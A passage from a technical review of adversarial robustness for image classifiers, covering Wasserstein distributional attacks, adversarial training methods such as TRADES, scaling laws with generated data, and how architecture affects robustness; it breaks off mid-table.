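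For two images with steepness 1 and 3 and p = 2, Υ is √5, or about 2.24. With a budget ε of 8/255, the attack moves the first image by 3.6/255 and the second by 10.7/255. The predicted rise in average loss is 2.24ε, compared with 2ε if both images moved by 8/255.

Bai and colleagues turned this into a version of PGD for the whole test set:

x(t+1) = proj[ x(t) + α · sign(∇ℓ) · (g/Υ)^(q−1) ]

The projection now keeps the test set as a whole within the budget, so how far each image can move depends on how far the others have moved. *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025) develops a variant for neural networks that manage financial risk. This variant expresses each change as a budget multiplied by a direction and updates both in every round.

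### A loss that ignores images already broken

With a shared budget, the loss also determines which images receive the budget. Cross-entropy is a poor guide because its gradient nearly vanishes on confidently classified images, as in the per-image test, and tends to be large on images the network already gets wrong. The attack can therefore use much of its budget on images that are already misclassified. The DLR loss from AutoAttack has the same weakness, since it can keep rising after the predicted label has changed.

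Bai and colleagues therefore proposed a rectified version, ReDLR, which equals the DLR loss while an image is classified correctly and zero once it is misclassified. The gradient for a misclassified image is also zero, so the attack uses no more of its perturbation budget on that image.

They tested the three losses with 50-step attacks on leading RobustBench networks. The table gives average robust accuracy in percent.

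| Attack | L-infinity, ε = 8/255 | Euclidean, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, p = ∞ | 57.66 | 75.78 |
| p = 2, cross-entropy | 61.32 | 74.62 |
| p = 2, DLR | 79.00 | 78.69 |
| p = 2, ReDLR | 45.46 | 61.69 |

Any perturbation AutoAttack can make is also allowed at p = 2, so for the L-infinity distance the true average accuracy at p = 2 can't be above AutoAttack's 57.66%. The attacks with the other two losses left accuracy at 61.32% and 79.00%, so they missed stronger perturbations that were available to them. ReDLR lowered accuracy by 12 points compared with AutoAttack, but this does not show that it came close to the worst case.

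Bai and colleagues also used their formula to estimate robust accuracy without running an attack. When an image changes from correct to wrong, its loss rises by roughly the gap between the typical losses on misclassified and correctly classified images. The average loss therefore rises by about that gap times the share of images that changed. If the gap is 2 and the formula predicts a rise of 0.4 in the average loss, at most about 20% of the images can have changed. For a WideResNet-28-10, the calculation takes about half a second per 100 images, while AutoAttack takes 401 seconds. The estimate is reliable only for small budgets. At a per-image budget of 8/255, the estimated lower limit on accuracy was above the accuracy under attack for some networks, so it was not a true lower limit.

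### Finding nearby errors before spending the budget

Le and colleagues first posted their paper in October 2025 as *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks* and have since revised it. Their revised attack uses a loss only to search for altered images, and then divides the budget by counting errors directly.

Le and colleagues give a reason for not maximising a loss throughout. If the correct class is barely ahead of nine equally likely alternatives, its probability is just over 0.1 and the cross-entropy loss is about 2.3, even though the label is right. If a wrong class is barely ahead of the correct one and the other eight have almost no probability, the loss is only about 0.7, but the label is wrong. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy may therefore prefer the first outcome. Le and colleagues prove that, judged by this loss, a classifier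 an attacker can fool on nearly every image may look better than one the attacker can't fool at all.

The search handles each correctly classified image separately. On CIFAR-10, it selects the three wrong classes with the highest logits and targets each in turn, taking at most 16 steps per class. Each step changes the pixel values by 2/255 in the direction that most raises the wrong class's logit relative to the correct one. If the label changes, the search halves the interval between the last correct image and the first wrong one eight times to find a point just past the boundary. It keeps the nearest error found across the three classes.

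The second stage is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that software can solve exactly:

maximise the total weight on misclassified images
subject to Σ_z wᵢ(z) = 1/N for every image i, and Σ wᵢ(z) · d(xᵢ, z)ᵖ ≤ εᵖ

Here N is the number of test images, and wᵢ(z) is the weight that moves from image i to candidate z. The original image is one of the candidates, so weight can stay on it. If each image has only one altered candidate, the solution is the rule from the four-image example, which moves weight to the nearest candidates first. For p = ∞, the program excludes candidates farther than ε from the original image.

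Any attack can supply the candidates, so Le and colleagues could compare different searches with the same budgeting stage. They used an L-infinity budget of 8/255 to test a defended ResNet-18 from RobustBench, which has 84.59% clean accuracy. The table gives its robust accuracy in percent.

| Source of the candidates | p = ∞ | p = 2 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 55.54 | 34.96 | 18.93 |
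| Attack from Bai and colleagues | 62.28 | 31.42 | 18.39 |
| Search by Le and colleagues | 58.54 | 25.19 | 12.89 |

AutoAttack is the strongest attack at p = ∞, the setting for which Croce and Hein designed it. It is weaker at p = 2 and p = 1, probably because most of its attacks look for any error within the limit rather than the nearest one. The search by Le and colleagues gives the lowest accuracies at these two settings and took four minutes, compared with 104 for AutoAttack.

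The budgeting stage also affects accuracy. With p = 2, the original attack from Bai and colleagues left 46.71% accuracy. Adding closer candidates and using the linear program to divide the budget lowered this to 31.42%. Part of the gain comes from halving the interval between an original image and an altered one, which removes unnecessary distance. In their wider comparison, this refinement alone lowered average accuracy across the four rival searches by 3 to 20 points at p = 1 and p = 2.

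Ten CIFAR-10 networks had an average accuracy under the strongest search of 29.52% at p = 2 and 17.97% at p = 1. One of the ten is undefended and scores zero, so the nine defended networks average about 32.8% and 20.0%. The most robust network, a large WideResNet by Bartoldson and colleagues with 93.68% clean accuracy, kept 73.82% at p = ∞, 42.57% at p = 2 and 28.53% at p = 1.

All these figures are upper limits. The search tries only three wrong classes, follows one path to each and stops at 32/255, so it may miss closer errors or find none. The linear program finds the best way to allocate the budget among the candidates it receives, but it can't account for candidates the search missed.

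### Training against a shared budget

Bai and colleagues noted in 2023 that papers on distributionally robust training motivated their methods with the shared budget but tested them with per-image attacks. Some newer papers still do this. For example, *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) tests its CIFAR-10 networks with ten steps of PGD under a fixed L-infinity limit for each image.

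Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also use per-image tests, although their training methods address a problem specific to moving whole distributions. If an attack alters each image separately, two images may each end up closer to the other's altered version than to their own. Swapping the two altered versions would produce the same attacked set at a lower transport cost. One of their methods allows such swaps between images in a training batch. Another generates the altered images with a second neural network whose structure ensures that no swap would lower the transport cost.

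Under AutoAttack with a Euclidean budget of 0.5, the method with the second network reached 57.71% accuracy and the one that exchanges altered images reached 54.47%, compared with 50.26% for ordinary adversarial training. These gains concern per-image robustness and do not show how well the networks resist an attacker who shares the budget across images. Both methods scored well below the 75.78% average of the leading networks that Bai and colleagues tested at the same budget, though Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues left out the extra techniques that such networks typically use.

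*Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025), the follow-up by Bai and colleagues, trains and tests networks against attacks with the shared budget. It extends TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images. To save computation, it fine-tunes networks that others have already trained for robustness.

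On five RobustBench networks, fine-tuning raised accuracy under a p = 2 attack by 1.15 to 9.66 percentage points, but per-image accuracy fell on three of the five. The gains were smaller for networks already trained on tens of millions of synthetic images.

The team tested the fine-tuned networks only with its own 20-step attack, so the gains are hard to interpret. On the nine defended CIFAR-10 networks that Le and colleagues tested, the 2023 attack by Bai and colleagues overstated accuracy at p = 2 by at least 12 to 25 points, depending on the network. Even the smallest of these errors is larger than the biggest gain from fine-tuning. The fine-tuned networks may still be more robust, since an attack can overstate accuracy by similar amounts before and after fine-tuning and still measure the gain correctly. But networks can also learn to resist the particular attack used in training, as some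 did with projected Sinkhorn. Running the search by Le and colleagues on the networks before and after fine-tuning would help show whether they became more robust.

### Would an attacker share a budget?

A limit on the average change makes sense if a defender inspects the images as a group, for example by monitoring the average noise in a large batch of uploads. An attacker could then alter most images slightly and a few heavily without raising the average too far.

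In most settings, however, a person or a filter looks at each image separately, so a heavily altered image is just as conspicuous when the attacker leaves others unchanged. To decide how much to alter one image, the optimal attacker also has to know how hard all the others are to break. Bai and colleagues assume perfect knowledge of both the network and the data distribution. Someone who attacks images one at a time as they arrive could only guess how much to alter each one.

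Another difficulty is that, at p = 1, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change about 16% of the images by 0.2, enough to make most of them unrecognisable. Mislabelling such an image is not much of a failure. The search by Le and colleagues avoids this problem because it never changes a pixel value by more than about 0.125.

Bai and colleagues also offer a justification that doesn't assume an attacker. New images from the same source never match the training set exactly, so good performance on every nearby distribution implies good performance on unseen data. The argument is valid but of little use for CIFAR-10, because their basic bound on the expected distance between a sample of N images and its source shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/n), where n is the number of pixel values. With n = 3,072, a hundred times as many images would reduce the bound by only about 0.15%. They mention other results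 that avoid this dependence on n under additional assumptions.

The distribution-level test is better read as a measure of average margin, where an image's margin is the smallest change that makes the network misclassify it. The best attack changes the images with the smallest margins first, so its result depends only on the margins. With p = 1, accuracy reaches zero when the budget equals the average margin, counting the margin of already misclassified images as zero. In the four-image example, the average margin is 0.04, whereas a per-image attack needs a budget of 0.09 to make the network misclassify all four.

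At p = 1, the attack on ResNet-18 broke 71.7% of all test images with an average budget of 8/255, so the average distance from a broken image to an error was at most 11.2/255. Most of the images that survive AutoAttack at 8/255 must therefore be misclassified under perturbations not much larger than that. A full curve of accuracy against the per-image budget would show this in more detail, because it contains every image's margin.

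Average margin can rank networks differently from the standard test. Le and colleagues tested two WideResNet-28-10 networks, one from Cui and colleagues (2024) and one from Xu and colleagues (2023). The table gives the lowest accuracy across the five searches, in percent.

| Network | Clean | p = ∞ | p = 2 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | 92.16 | 67.84 | 35.17 | 22.12 |
| Xu and colleagues | 93.69 | 65.84 | 40.76 | 27.69 |

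The network from Xu and colleagues does worse at p = ∞, but at p = 2 and p = 1 it does better under all five searches. This suggests that fewer of its images have margins above 8/255, but that those images tend to have larger margins. The evidence is not conclusive, because the search that gives the lowest results at p = 2 and p = 1 seems to work less well on this network. At p = ∞, that search is 6.3 points behind the best search on this network but only 2.3 points behind on the other, so it may overestimate some of the larger margins.

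## Adversarial training against L-infinity attacks

The networks that best withstand AutoAttack were trained on adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues introduced the standard form of this training in 2017. Later researchers kept the basic procedure but changed the loss, reduced overfitting and added far more training images. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity radius of 8/255 rose from about 44% to about 74%.

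### One training step

The objective of Mądry and colleagues is min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, here with a budget of 8/255, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. Nobody can solve either part exactly for a deep network, so training alternates between approximate solutions to both.

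Each training step begins with a small batch of images, randomly cropped and flipped. The program moves each image to a random point within the budget and runs seven rounds of PGD with a step size of 2/255. It then computes the loss on only the attacked images, with their original labels, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. It attacks the next batch using the updated network.

Each weight update treats the perturbations as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut for smooth functions. At the worst perturbation, no tiny allowed change to the image can raise the loss, so only the direct effect of the weights matters. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because neural networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds the maximum only approximately. The support for the shortcut is empirical, as the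 loss on attacked training images fell steadily during training.

Training also needs a strong attack. Networks trained on the single-step fast gradient sign method with a large budget learned to handle the narrow range of images that this attack produces and had no robustness against PGD. Training on projected Sinkhorn, the weak Wasserstein attack, led to similar overfitting on MNIST.

### The 2017 result

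The original CIFAR-10 result is now mainly of historical interest. Adversarial training lowered the network's clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%, but the network kept 45.8% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, and the released version kept 44.04% under AutoAttack. Unlike many defences of the following years, it lost little accuracy under stronger testing.

To be effective, an attacker has to target this network specifically. When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on an ordinarily trained copy, the defended network still classified 86.0% of the resulting images correctly.

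Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split errors under attack into natural error, the share of images that a classifier gets wrong even without an attack, and boundary error, the share that it gets right until an attacker alters them. For the 2017 network under 20 steps of PGD, the natural error is 12.7% and the boundary error is 41.5%, so most of the failures are on images that the network classifies correctly without an attack.

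### A separate penalty for changing the output

Zhang and colleagues used this split to design TRADES, a training method whose loss has one term for each kind of error. In the notation of *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), the loss for one image is

ℓ(x, y) + β · KL( p(x′) ‖ p(x) )

The first term is the cross-entropy loss on the clean image x. In the second, p(x) and p(x′) are the network's ten class probabilities for the clean and the attacked image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. The attack maximises this divergence instead of the cross-entropy, so it searches for the image that changes the output most.

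Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the attacked one, and assigns the rest to a single wrong class. The clean term is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.31. With β = 5, the total loss is 1.66, nearly all of it from the change in output. Although both predictions are already correct, the network can lower this loss by making them more similar. A higher β puts more weight on this similarity and less on clean accuracy.

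### Robust overfitting

Adversarially trained networks tend to overfit. After a certain point in training, their robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on the test images. *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) measures this overfitting by the gap in robust accuracy that develops during training. Its networks train for 200 passes through the training set, and the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight changes, falls by a factor of 10 after 100 passes and again after 150.

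The remedy that needs the least computation is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the point in training when robust accuracy on held-out images was highest. Stopping time also affects comparisons between methods, because a new loss can look better only because its training stopped at a better time. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) used early stopping and found that TRADES still beat plain adversarial training, with and without extra training images. Some researchers had suggested that plain adversarial training could match the best newer methods. MART, a later method that treats correctly and incorrectly classified images differently, did not consistently improve on plain adversarial training.

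Adversarial weight perturbation aims to reduce overfitting by perturbing the weights as well as the image. Before each update, it shifts the weights slightly in a direction that raises the loss on the attacked images, computes the gradient at the shifted weights, and applies the update to the original weights. This favours networks whose loss stays low when the weights change a little, and such networks usually do better on new images. In *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (2021), a wide residual network trained this way kept 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack. This is nine points more than the 2017 network, but the two also differ in architecture and other training settings, so weight perturbation probably accounts for only part of the gain.

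Weight averaging is a simpler technique that keeps a running average of the network's weights during training and uses that average as the final weights. This smooths out the effect of the last few batches. Most leading methods combine several of these techniques, so it is hard to say how much each one contributes.

### From 50,000 images to hundreds of millions

A network that overfits to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images should benefit from more images. Unlabelled images are easy to collect, and a classifier trained in the ordinary way can label them. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* gives a version of TRADES that trains on both sets, with separate weights in the loss for the labelled and unlabelled images. Some of the classifier's labels will be wrong, but the part of the loss that penalises changes in the network's prediction under attack doesn't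 use labels. Carmon and colleagues' network, which was trained on extra images, had 59.53% accuracy under attack in Croce and Hein's 2020 tests.

Researchers can use image generators to enlarge the training set without collecting more photographs. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in steps. After learning from the CIFAR-10 training images, it can produce as many new ones as time allows. Researchers have trained robust classifiers on as many as 50 million of these images, a thousand times the size of the original training set.

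The quality of the generated images also affects robustness. Wang and colleagues (2023) used a better diffusion model and reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, about four points more than one of the top networks on an early version of the RobustBench leaderboard. Peng and colleagues (2023) raised this to 71.07% by changing the classifier's architecture.

### Scaling laws

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied the limits of this approach in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained wide residual networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They followed Wang and colleagues' recipe, using ten steps of PGD, TRADES with β = 5, and weight averaging.

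The images came from seven generator settings. The team measured the quality of each by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower is better, and 0 is a perfect score. The worst setting scored 35.54 and the best 1.65.

They then fitted a formula that predicts the TRADES loss on attacked test images from the number of parameters N, the number of training images D and the FID, written F here. With their fitted values, it reads

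loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 · (1 + F)^−0.28 / D^0.23 + 0.48 · (1 + F)^0.16

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. The third depends on neither, so it sets a minimum loss for each level of image quality. The formula also accurately predicted the loss for two generator settings left out of the fit.

Their best network has 366 million parameters and was trained on 500 million images, counting repeats, with one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven generated ones. The generated images came from a pool of about 300 million distinct images. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The network labels 93.68% of clean images correctly and 73.71% under AutoAttack.

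Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a line that converts loss into accuracy: accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss. Putting the best network's figures into both formulas gives a rough breakdown of what limits its accuracy.

| Source of loss | Loss | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Limited network size | 0.06 | 4 |
| Limited number of images | 0.08 | 6 |
| Imperfect generated images | 0.08 | 6 |
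| Remainder | 0.48 | 10 |

The predicted accuracy is about 74%, close to the measured accuracy. It would be about 84% with an unlimited network and unlimited images of the current quality. Only perfect generated images would raise it to the ceiling of about 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues report.

The formula also indicated that Wang and colleagues' network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training set. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore used the same computation to train a network of 79 million parameters on more images. It reached 71.59%, almost a percentage point higher than Wang and colleagues' network. Another of their networks, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7%.

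The ceiling is much less certain than these short-range predictions. The best network has a loss of about 0.7, so a floor of 0.48 is far outside the tested range. The relationship between loss and accuracy also can't stay linear all the way down, because it would give an accuracy of 126% at zero loss. The team fitted a second formula with a floor of 0.52, which the same line converts to an accuracy of about 87%.

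Even if the ceiling is right, nobody could reach it by scaling alone. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance, which they put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations with unlimited CIFAR-10 data. That is several hundred million times the computation used for their best network, and it would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

### The highest scores

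Bunzel lists one network with a higher AutoAttack score, 75.28%. It uses MeanSparse, which Amini and colleagues published in 2024. MeanSparse modifies a trained network by replacing internal values close to their average with the average, which removes some of the small changes that an attack causes. The network has the same architecture as the best one from Bartoldson and colleagues and almost the same clean accuracy, so it is probably a modified version of that network.

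That record is doubtful, because the RobustBench software lists what is probably the same network at 73.10%. If that figure is correct, MeanSparse did not improve the network, and the unmodified version is still ahead at 73.71%.

| Network | AutoAttack accuracy in percent | New ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues (2017) | 44.04 | Training on PGD images |
| Carmon and colleagues (2019) | 59.53 | Extra photographs |
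| Wang and colleagues (2023) | 70.69 | Better generated images |
| Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) | 73.71 | More generated images and a larger network |

The networks also differ in other ways, so comparing rows does not isolate the effect of each ingredient. Bunzel compiled the leaderboard's results in July 2026 and found no entry newer than 2024.

### The price in clean accuracy and computation

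Adversarial training lowered the 2017 network's clean accuracy by 7.9 points, which is typical. For 41 of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks, Bunzel found published results for exactly the same architecture with ordinary training. On average, the defended versions were 7.92 points less accurate on clean images, with losses ranging from 2.18 to 15.76 points.

The 98 networks had an average clean accuracy 12.01 percentage points below that of the best ordinary classifier of any design, which reached 99.5%. The gap was only 5.85 points for the ten most robust networks, so the most robust networks did not lose the most clean accuracy. The average clean accuracy of newly published defences rose from 84.56% in 2020 to 93.16% in 2023, probably in part because training on generated images improves accuracy on both clean and attacked images. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary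 one, had the smallest gap, at 4.27 points.

These comparisons may understate how much clean accuracy the newest networks lose through adversarial training. Defended networks trained on hundreds of millions of extra images are being compared with ordinary networks mostly trained on 50,000. The ordinary networks might also improve with the same extra images.

The six-point gap means about 630 errors per 10,000 clean images instead of 50. Whether the extra errors are worth accepting depends on how often attacks occur. If the 99.5% classifier fails on every attacked image, as RobustBench's undefended network does at 8/255, the best network from Bartoldson and colleagues makes fewer mistakes overall only when more than about 7% of images are attacked. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If a successful attack does more harm than an ordinary error, robust training becomes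 worthwhile at a lower attack rate.

Adversarial training also takes much more compute than ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues measure this in forward passes, where one forward pass is a single run of the network on a batch. An ordinary training step takes the equivalent of about three. In their version of adversarial training, the ten PGD steps take 20, because each runs the network and traces the gradient back to the image. The attack also needs the network's output on the clean images, which adds one. Computing the TRADES loss and updating the weights adds another six. The total is 27, about nine times the compute of an ordinary step. Classifying an image after training takes no more compute than usual.

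### AI agents as designers of training methods

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could invent better methods for 140 machine-learning problems. In one task, adversarial training against L-infinity attacks, an agent could rewrite the loss and the attack used in training, but not the training data, the architecture or the learning-rate schedule. It saw working code for existing methods, including TRADES, both alone and combined with adversarial weight perturbation. It could take up to 20 actions, including at most three test runs, and could not search the web.

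The expert reviewers considered GPT-5.4's method the most distinctive. Its attack raises the cross-entropy and pushes the highest wrong logit above the correct one. Its loss then gives more weight to images that the network classifies with little confidence or by a narrow margin.

Qwen 3.6 Plus's method was closer to TRADES. It added a cross-entropy term for the attacked image and multiplied both this term and the divergence by 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class on the attacked image. An image with p = 0.2 gets eight times the weight of one with p = 0.9. Of the five agents' methods, this method did best on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and worst on MNIST.

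Neither method is a clear advance on human work. Lyu and colleagues report average scores for a group of eight tasks that also covers attacks, privacy and unlearning (removing what a network learned from certain data). Each measure is scaled so that the worst existing method scores 0 and the best scores 50. The best human methods averaged 45.6, GPT-5.4 averaged 39.4, and the other four agents averaged between 26.2 and 33.5. These averages are weak evidence about adversarial training in particular, and stronger models have appeared since.

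The task also ruled out using more and better training images, which is probably the change that has helped most since 2017. An agent that could generate images or choose the network's size would have had more room to improve robustness.

### Does the budget make some images ambiguous?

The best network still misclassifies 26% of the test images under attack. According to the scaling laws, much of this error comes from limits on data, network size and image quality. Some of it may also arise because a change of 8/255 can turn an image into a picture of something else, making the original label wrong.

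Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled each image, and the team members also rated their confidence as low or high. The team members were right about 64% of the time on average, and GPT-4 was right 44% of the time. If people labelled the other 7,371 attacked images perfectly, average human accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

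The team called an image valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. They found 1,902 valid images and 727 invalid ones. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Some of these images clearly showed features of a bird, a deer or a dog that were absent from the original.

The budget makes some images ambiguous, but this can't explain most of the gap, because 72% of the failures are valid images that people can usually still recognise.

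The count of 727 invalid images may also overstate the attack's effect. The people were about 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the originals. If that means percentage points, they mislabelled about 11% of the originals, which are small and sometimes hard to make out. The average person mislabelled about 950 attacked images, and would then have got roughly 300 of them wrong without the attack. That leaves about 650 images, or 6.5% of the test set, that the attack itself made unrecognisable to the average person.

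The true number may well be higher. Nobody checked the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, and some of those may be ambiguous too. The attack was also designed to fool the network, and one designed to fool people might fool them more often. The estimate is rough because there were only three participants, all from the research team.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose leaving invalid images out of the test, which raises their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. The adjustment is one-sided because it removes only images that the network got wrong. A fair version would also remove ambiguous images that it got right. The images would need to be checked separately for other networks, since the attack produces different ones for each network.

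The human estimate and the predicted ceiling are both about 90%, but this match is weaker evidence than it seems because either figure could easily be off by several points. The ceiling comes from a long extrapolation, and the human figure is based on three people and assumes they would make no mistakes on the remaining images.

Adversarial training can also produce ambiguous images. Bartoldson and colleagues show a picture of a horse that their ten-step training attack turned into something between a horse and a dog. The network still has to learn to call it a horse. If such images are common, they may account for part of the loss in clean accuracy, and using a smaller perturbation budget for easily altered images might reduce that loss.

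## How architecture affects robustness

A network's architecture consists of the operations it applies, their order and the number of each. The designer chooses it before training sets the weights. Some architectures might resist attacks even after ordinary training, and some might gain more than others from adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, ordinarily trained networks differ in robustness mainly at budgets far below 8/255. Adversarially trained networks do differ at 8/255, but usually by only a few percentage points when they are of similar size.

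### Networks with ordinary training

In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) attacked every network in NAS-Bench-201, a catalogue of small networks for research on automatic network design. The networks share one outline and differ only in a repeated unit, the cell. Each of a cell's six connections can be a 3×3 convolution (which computes each output value from a 3×3 patch of its input), a 1×1 convolution, an average over neighbouring values, an unchanged copy of the input, or nothing. This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, of which 6,466 are distinct.

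Jung and colleagues ran four L-infinity attacks, including PGD and Square, at budgets from 0.1/255 to 8/255, and averaged each network's accuracy over all of them. Among 408 networks with the same number of parameters, this average ranged from 21% to 40%. Most of the best 20 applied their two 3×3 convolutions one after the other. The team concludes that careful design could double a network's robustness without making it larger.

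That doubling does not mean that any of the networks withstands a budget of 8/255. Three of the attacks used budgets of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8, all divided by 255. If one network kept 94% accuracy up to 0.5/255 and another kept it up to 1/255, and both fell to zero at the next budget, their average accuracies across the seven budgets would be 27% and 40%. Neither would have any robustness from 2/255 upwards.

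Accuracy under attack was already low at a perturbation size of 1/255. A search for the cell with the best clean accuracy found networks that averaged 94.65% on clean images and 18.74% under Auto-PGD. Searching instead for the best accuracy under the fast gradient sign method raised Auto-PGD accuracy to 23.18%. One network in the catalogue kept 54.02%, but this outlier may overstate its robustness because the attack used only the cross-entropy loss, which can fail on very confident networks.

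A simple approximation explains why such differences vanish at 8/255. For small changes, the distance from an image to the nearest error is roughly the correct logit's lead over the runner-up, divided by the sum of the absolute values of that lead's gradient entries. An architecture that halves this sum doubles the distance. If the distance grows from 0.5/255 to 1/255, an attack at 0.75/255 no longer succeeds, but resisting one at 8/255 would require a sixteenfold increase. Consistent with this, the undefended WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench has no robust accuracy at 8/255.

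Jung and colleagues also measured how steeply each network's outputs change with its input. This slope predicted the networks' ranking well at small budgets but not at larger ones, especially under Auto-PGD.

Vision transformers, a newer family of image classifiers, also seem vulnerable to adversarial attacks. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites a 2021 comparison by Bai and colleagues, in which transformers were not inherently more robust than convolutional networks under the same training settings. Mo and colleagues reached a similar result for ordinary training in 2022.

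### The same catalogue after adversarial training

In *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained all 6,466 networks on seven-step PGD images with a budget of 8/255. They then compared the new ranking with Jung and colleagues' ranking using rank correlation, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Measured after ordinary training | Rank correlation with PGD accuracy after adversarial training |
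|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.970 |
| Accuracy under the fast gradient sign method, 8/255 | 0.937 |
| Accuracy under PGD, 8/255 | 0.382 |

A network's clean accuracy after ordinary training is therefore a better predictor of its robustness after adversarial training than its accuracy under PGD after ordinary training. This is probably because PGD at 8/255 defeats nearly all ordinarily trained networks, so their ranking under attack is mostly noise.

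The high correlation for clean accuracy comes partly from networks that learn badly under any training, such as those whose cells contain almost no convolutions. The rankings agree less among the best networks, where there is also little to gain. The best network in the catalogue kept 48.2% accuracy under PGD, while the best of 150 random networks averaged about 47%. Both teams found that the direct connection from a cell's input to its output works best without a convolution.

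### Width and depth

Most work on adversarial training uses wide residual networks. In WideResNet-34-10, for example, 34 is the number of layers and 10 is the widening factor, which multiplies the number of channels (the grids of values that each layer computes). Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of parameters.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, tested whether the extra width helps. They point out that an image counts as robust only if the network labels it correctly and the attack cannot change that label. They therefore measured stability separately, as the share of images whose predicted label, right or wrong, stays the same under attack. The table gives their results, in percent, for 34-layer networks trained with TRADES and attacked with 20 steps of PGD. β is the weight that TRADES puts on keeping the output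 unchanged.

| Widening factor | Clean, β = 6 | Stable, β = 6 | Robust, β = 6 | Best β | Robust, best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.26 | 69.33 | 47.81 | 9 | 48.01 |
| 5 | 84.44 | 68.27 | 54.45 | 12 | 55.61 |
| 10 | 84.90 | 67.25 | 54.18 | 18 | 56.43 |

With β fixed at 6, the widest network is slightly less robust than the medium one. It classifies more clean images correctly, but attacks can change its labels more easily. Raising β corrects this but lowers clean accuracy by 2.7 points. Earlier researchers tuned β on small networks and reused the same value on large ones, so they underestimated the benefit of width.

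To explain this, Wu, Chen and colleagues prove that an upper bound on the gradient's size grows with the square root of the network's width. The proof covers only simple fully connected networks, and a higher upper bound does not necessarily mean larger gradients. But they also measured the gradients of wide residual networks during training and found that wider networks generally had larger ones.

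Robustness also depends on where in the network the capacity sits. A wide residual network has three stages, which process values on grids of 32×32, 16×16 and 8×8. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) varied the number of blocks in each stage of WideResNet-34-10 and adversarially trained all 125 combinations. The standard design, with five blocks per stage, ranked 45th for robustness. The best had nine, seven and one blocks, and half as many parameters as the standard design. Among networks with about 20 million parameters, accuracy under PGD attack varied by about six points.

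Reducing the last stage's width factor from 10 to 4 worked about as well as removing blocks, and left an even smaller network. Removing the last stage lowered accuracy by two points. The team again explains the results by how fast the output can change with the input. Every layer can amplify a change, and the last stage affects the output most directly. The early stages seem to need their capacity to learn from attacked images.

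Doubling the width of this slimmer design gives WRN-34-R, which has 68 million parameters. Its AutoAttack accuracy was higher than that of a standard WideResNet-34-12 (66 million parameters) by 0.85 points with plain adversarial training, 1.63 points with TRADES and 0.60 points with 500,000 extra images.

The two networks have the same number of parameters, but WRN-34-R needs 19.1 billion operations per image and WideResNet-34-12 needs 9.6 billion, according to *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022). A channel in an early stage has no more parameters than one in a late stage, but the network applies it at many more positions. Part of the gain may therefore come from using about twice the computation.

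Huang, Lu and colleagues held computation fixed instead. They adversarially trained more than 1,200 residual networks in total. Robust accuracy was highest in deep, narrow networks, where the ratio of the number of blocks to the sum of the three widening factors was about 7 to 3. Their smallest design has 14, 14 and 7 blocks with widening factors of 5, 7 and 3. It was more robust than WideResNet-70-16, a standard network with 14 times as many parameters and eight times the computation.

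### Changes to the blocks

Huang, Lu and colleagues also changed the residual block, the group of layers that the network repeats. They started from a network of about 267 million parameters and kept its size and computation nearly constant. All accuracies are percentages measured under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255.

| Block | Robust accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
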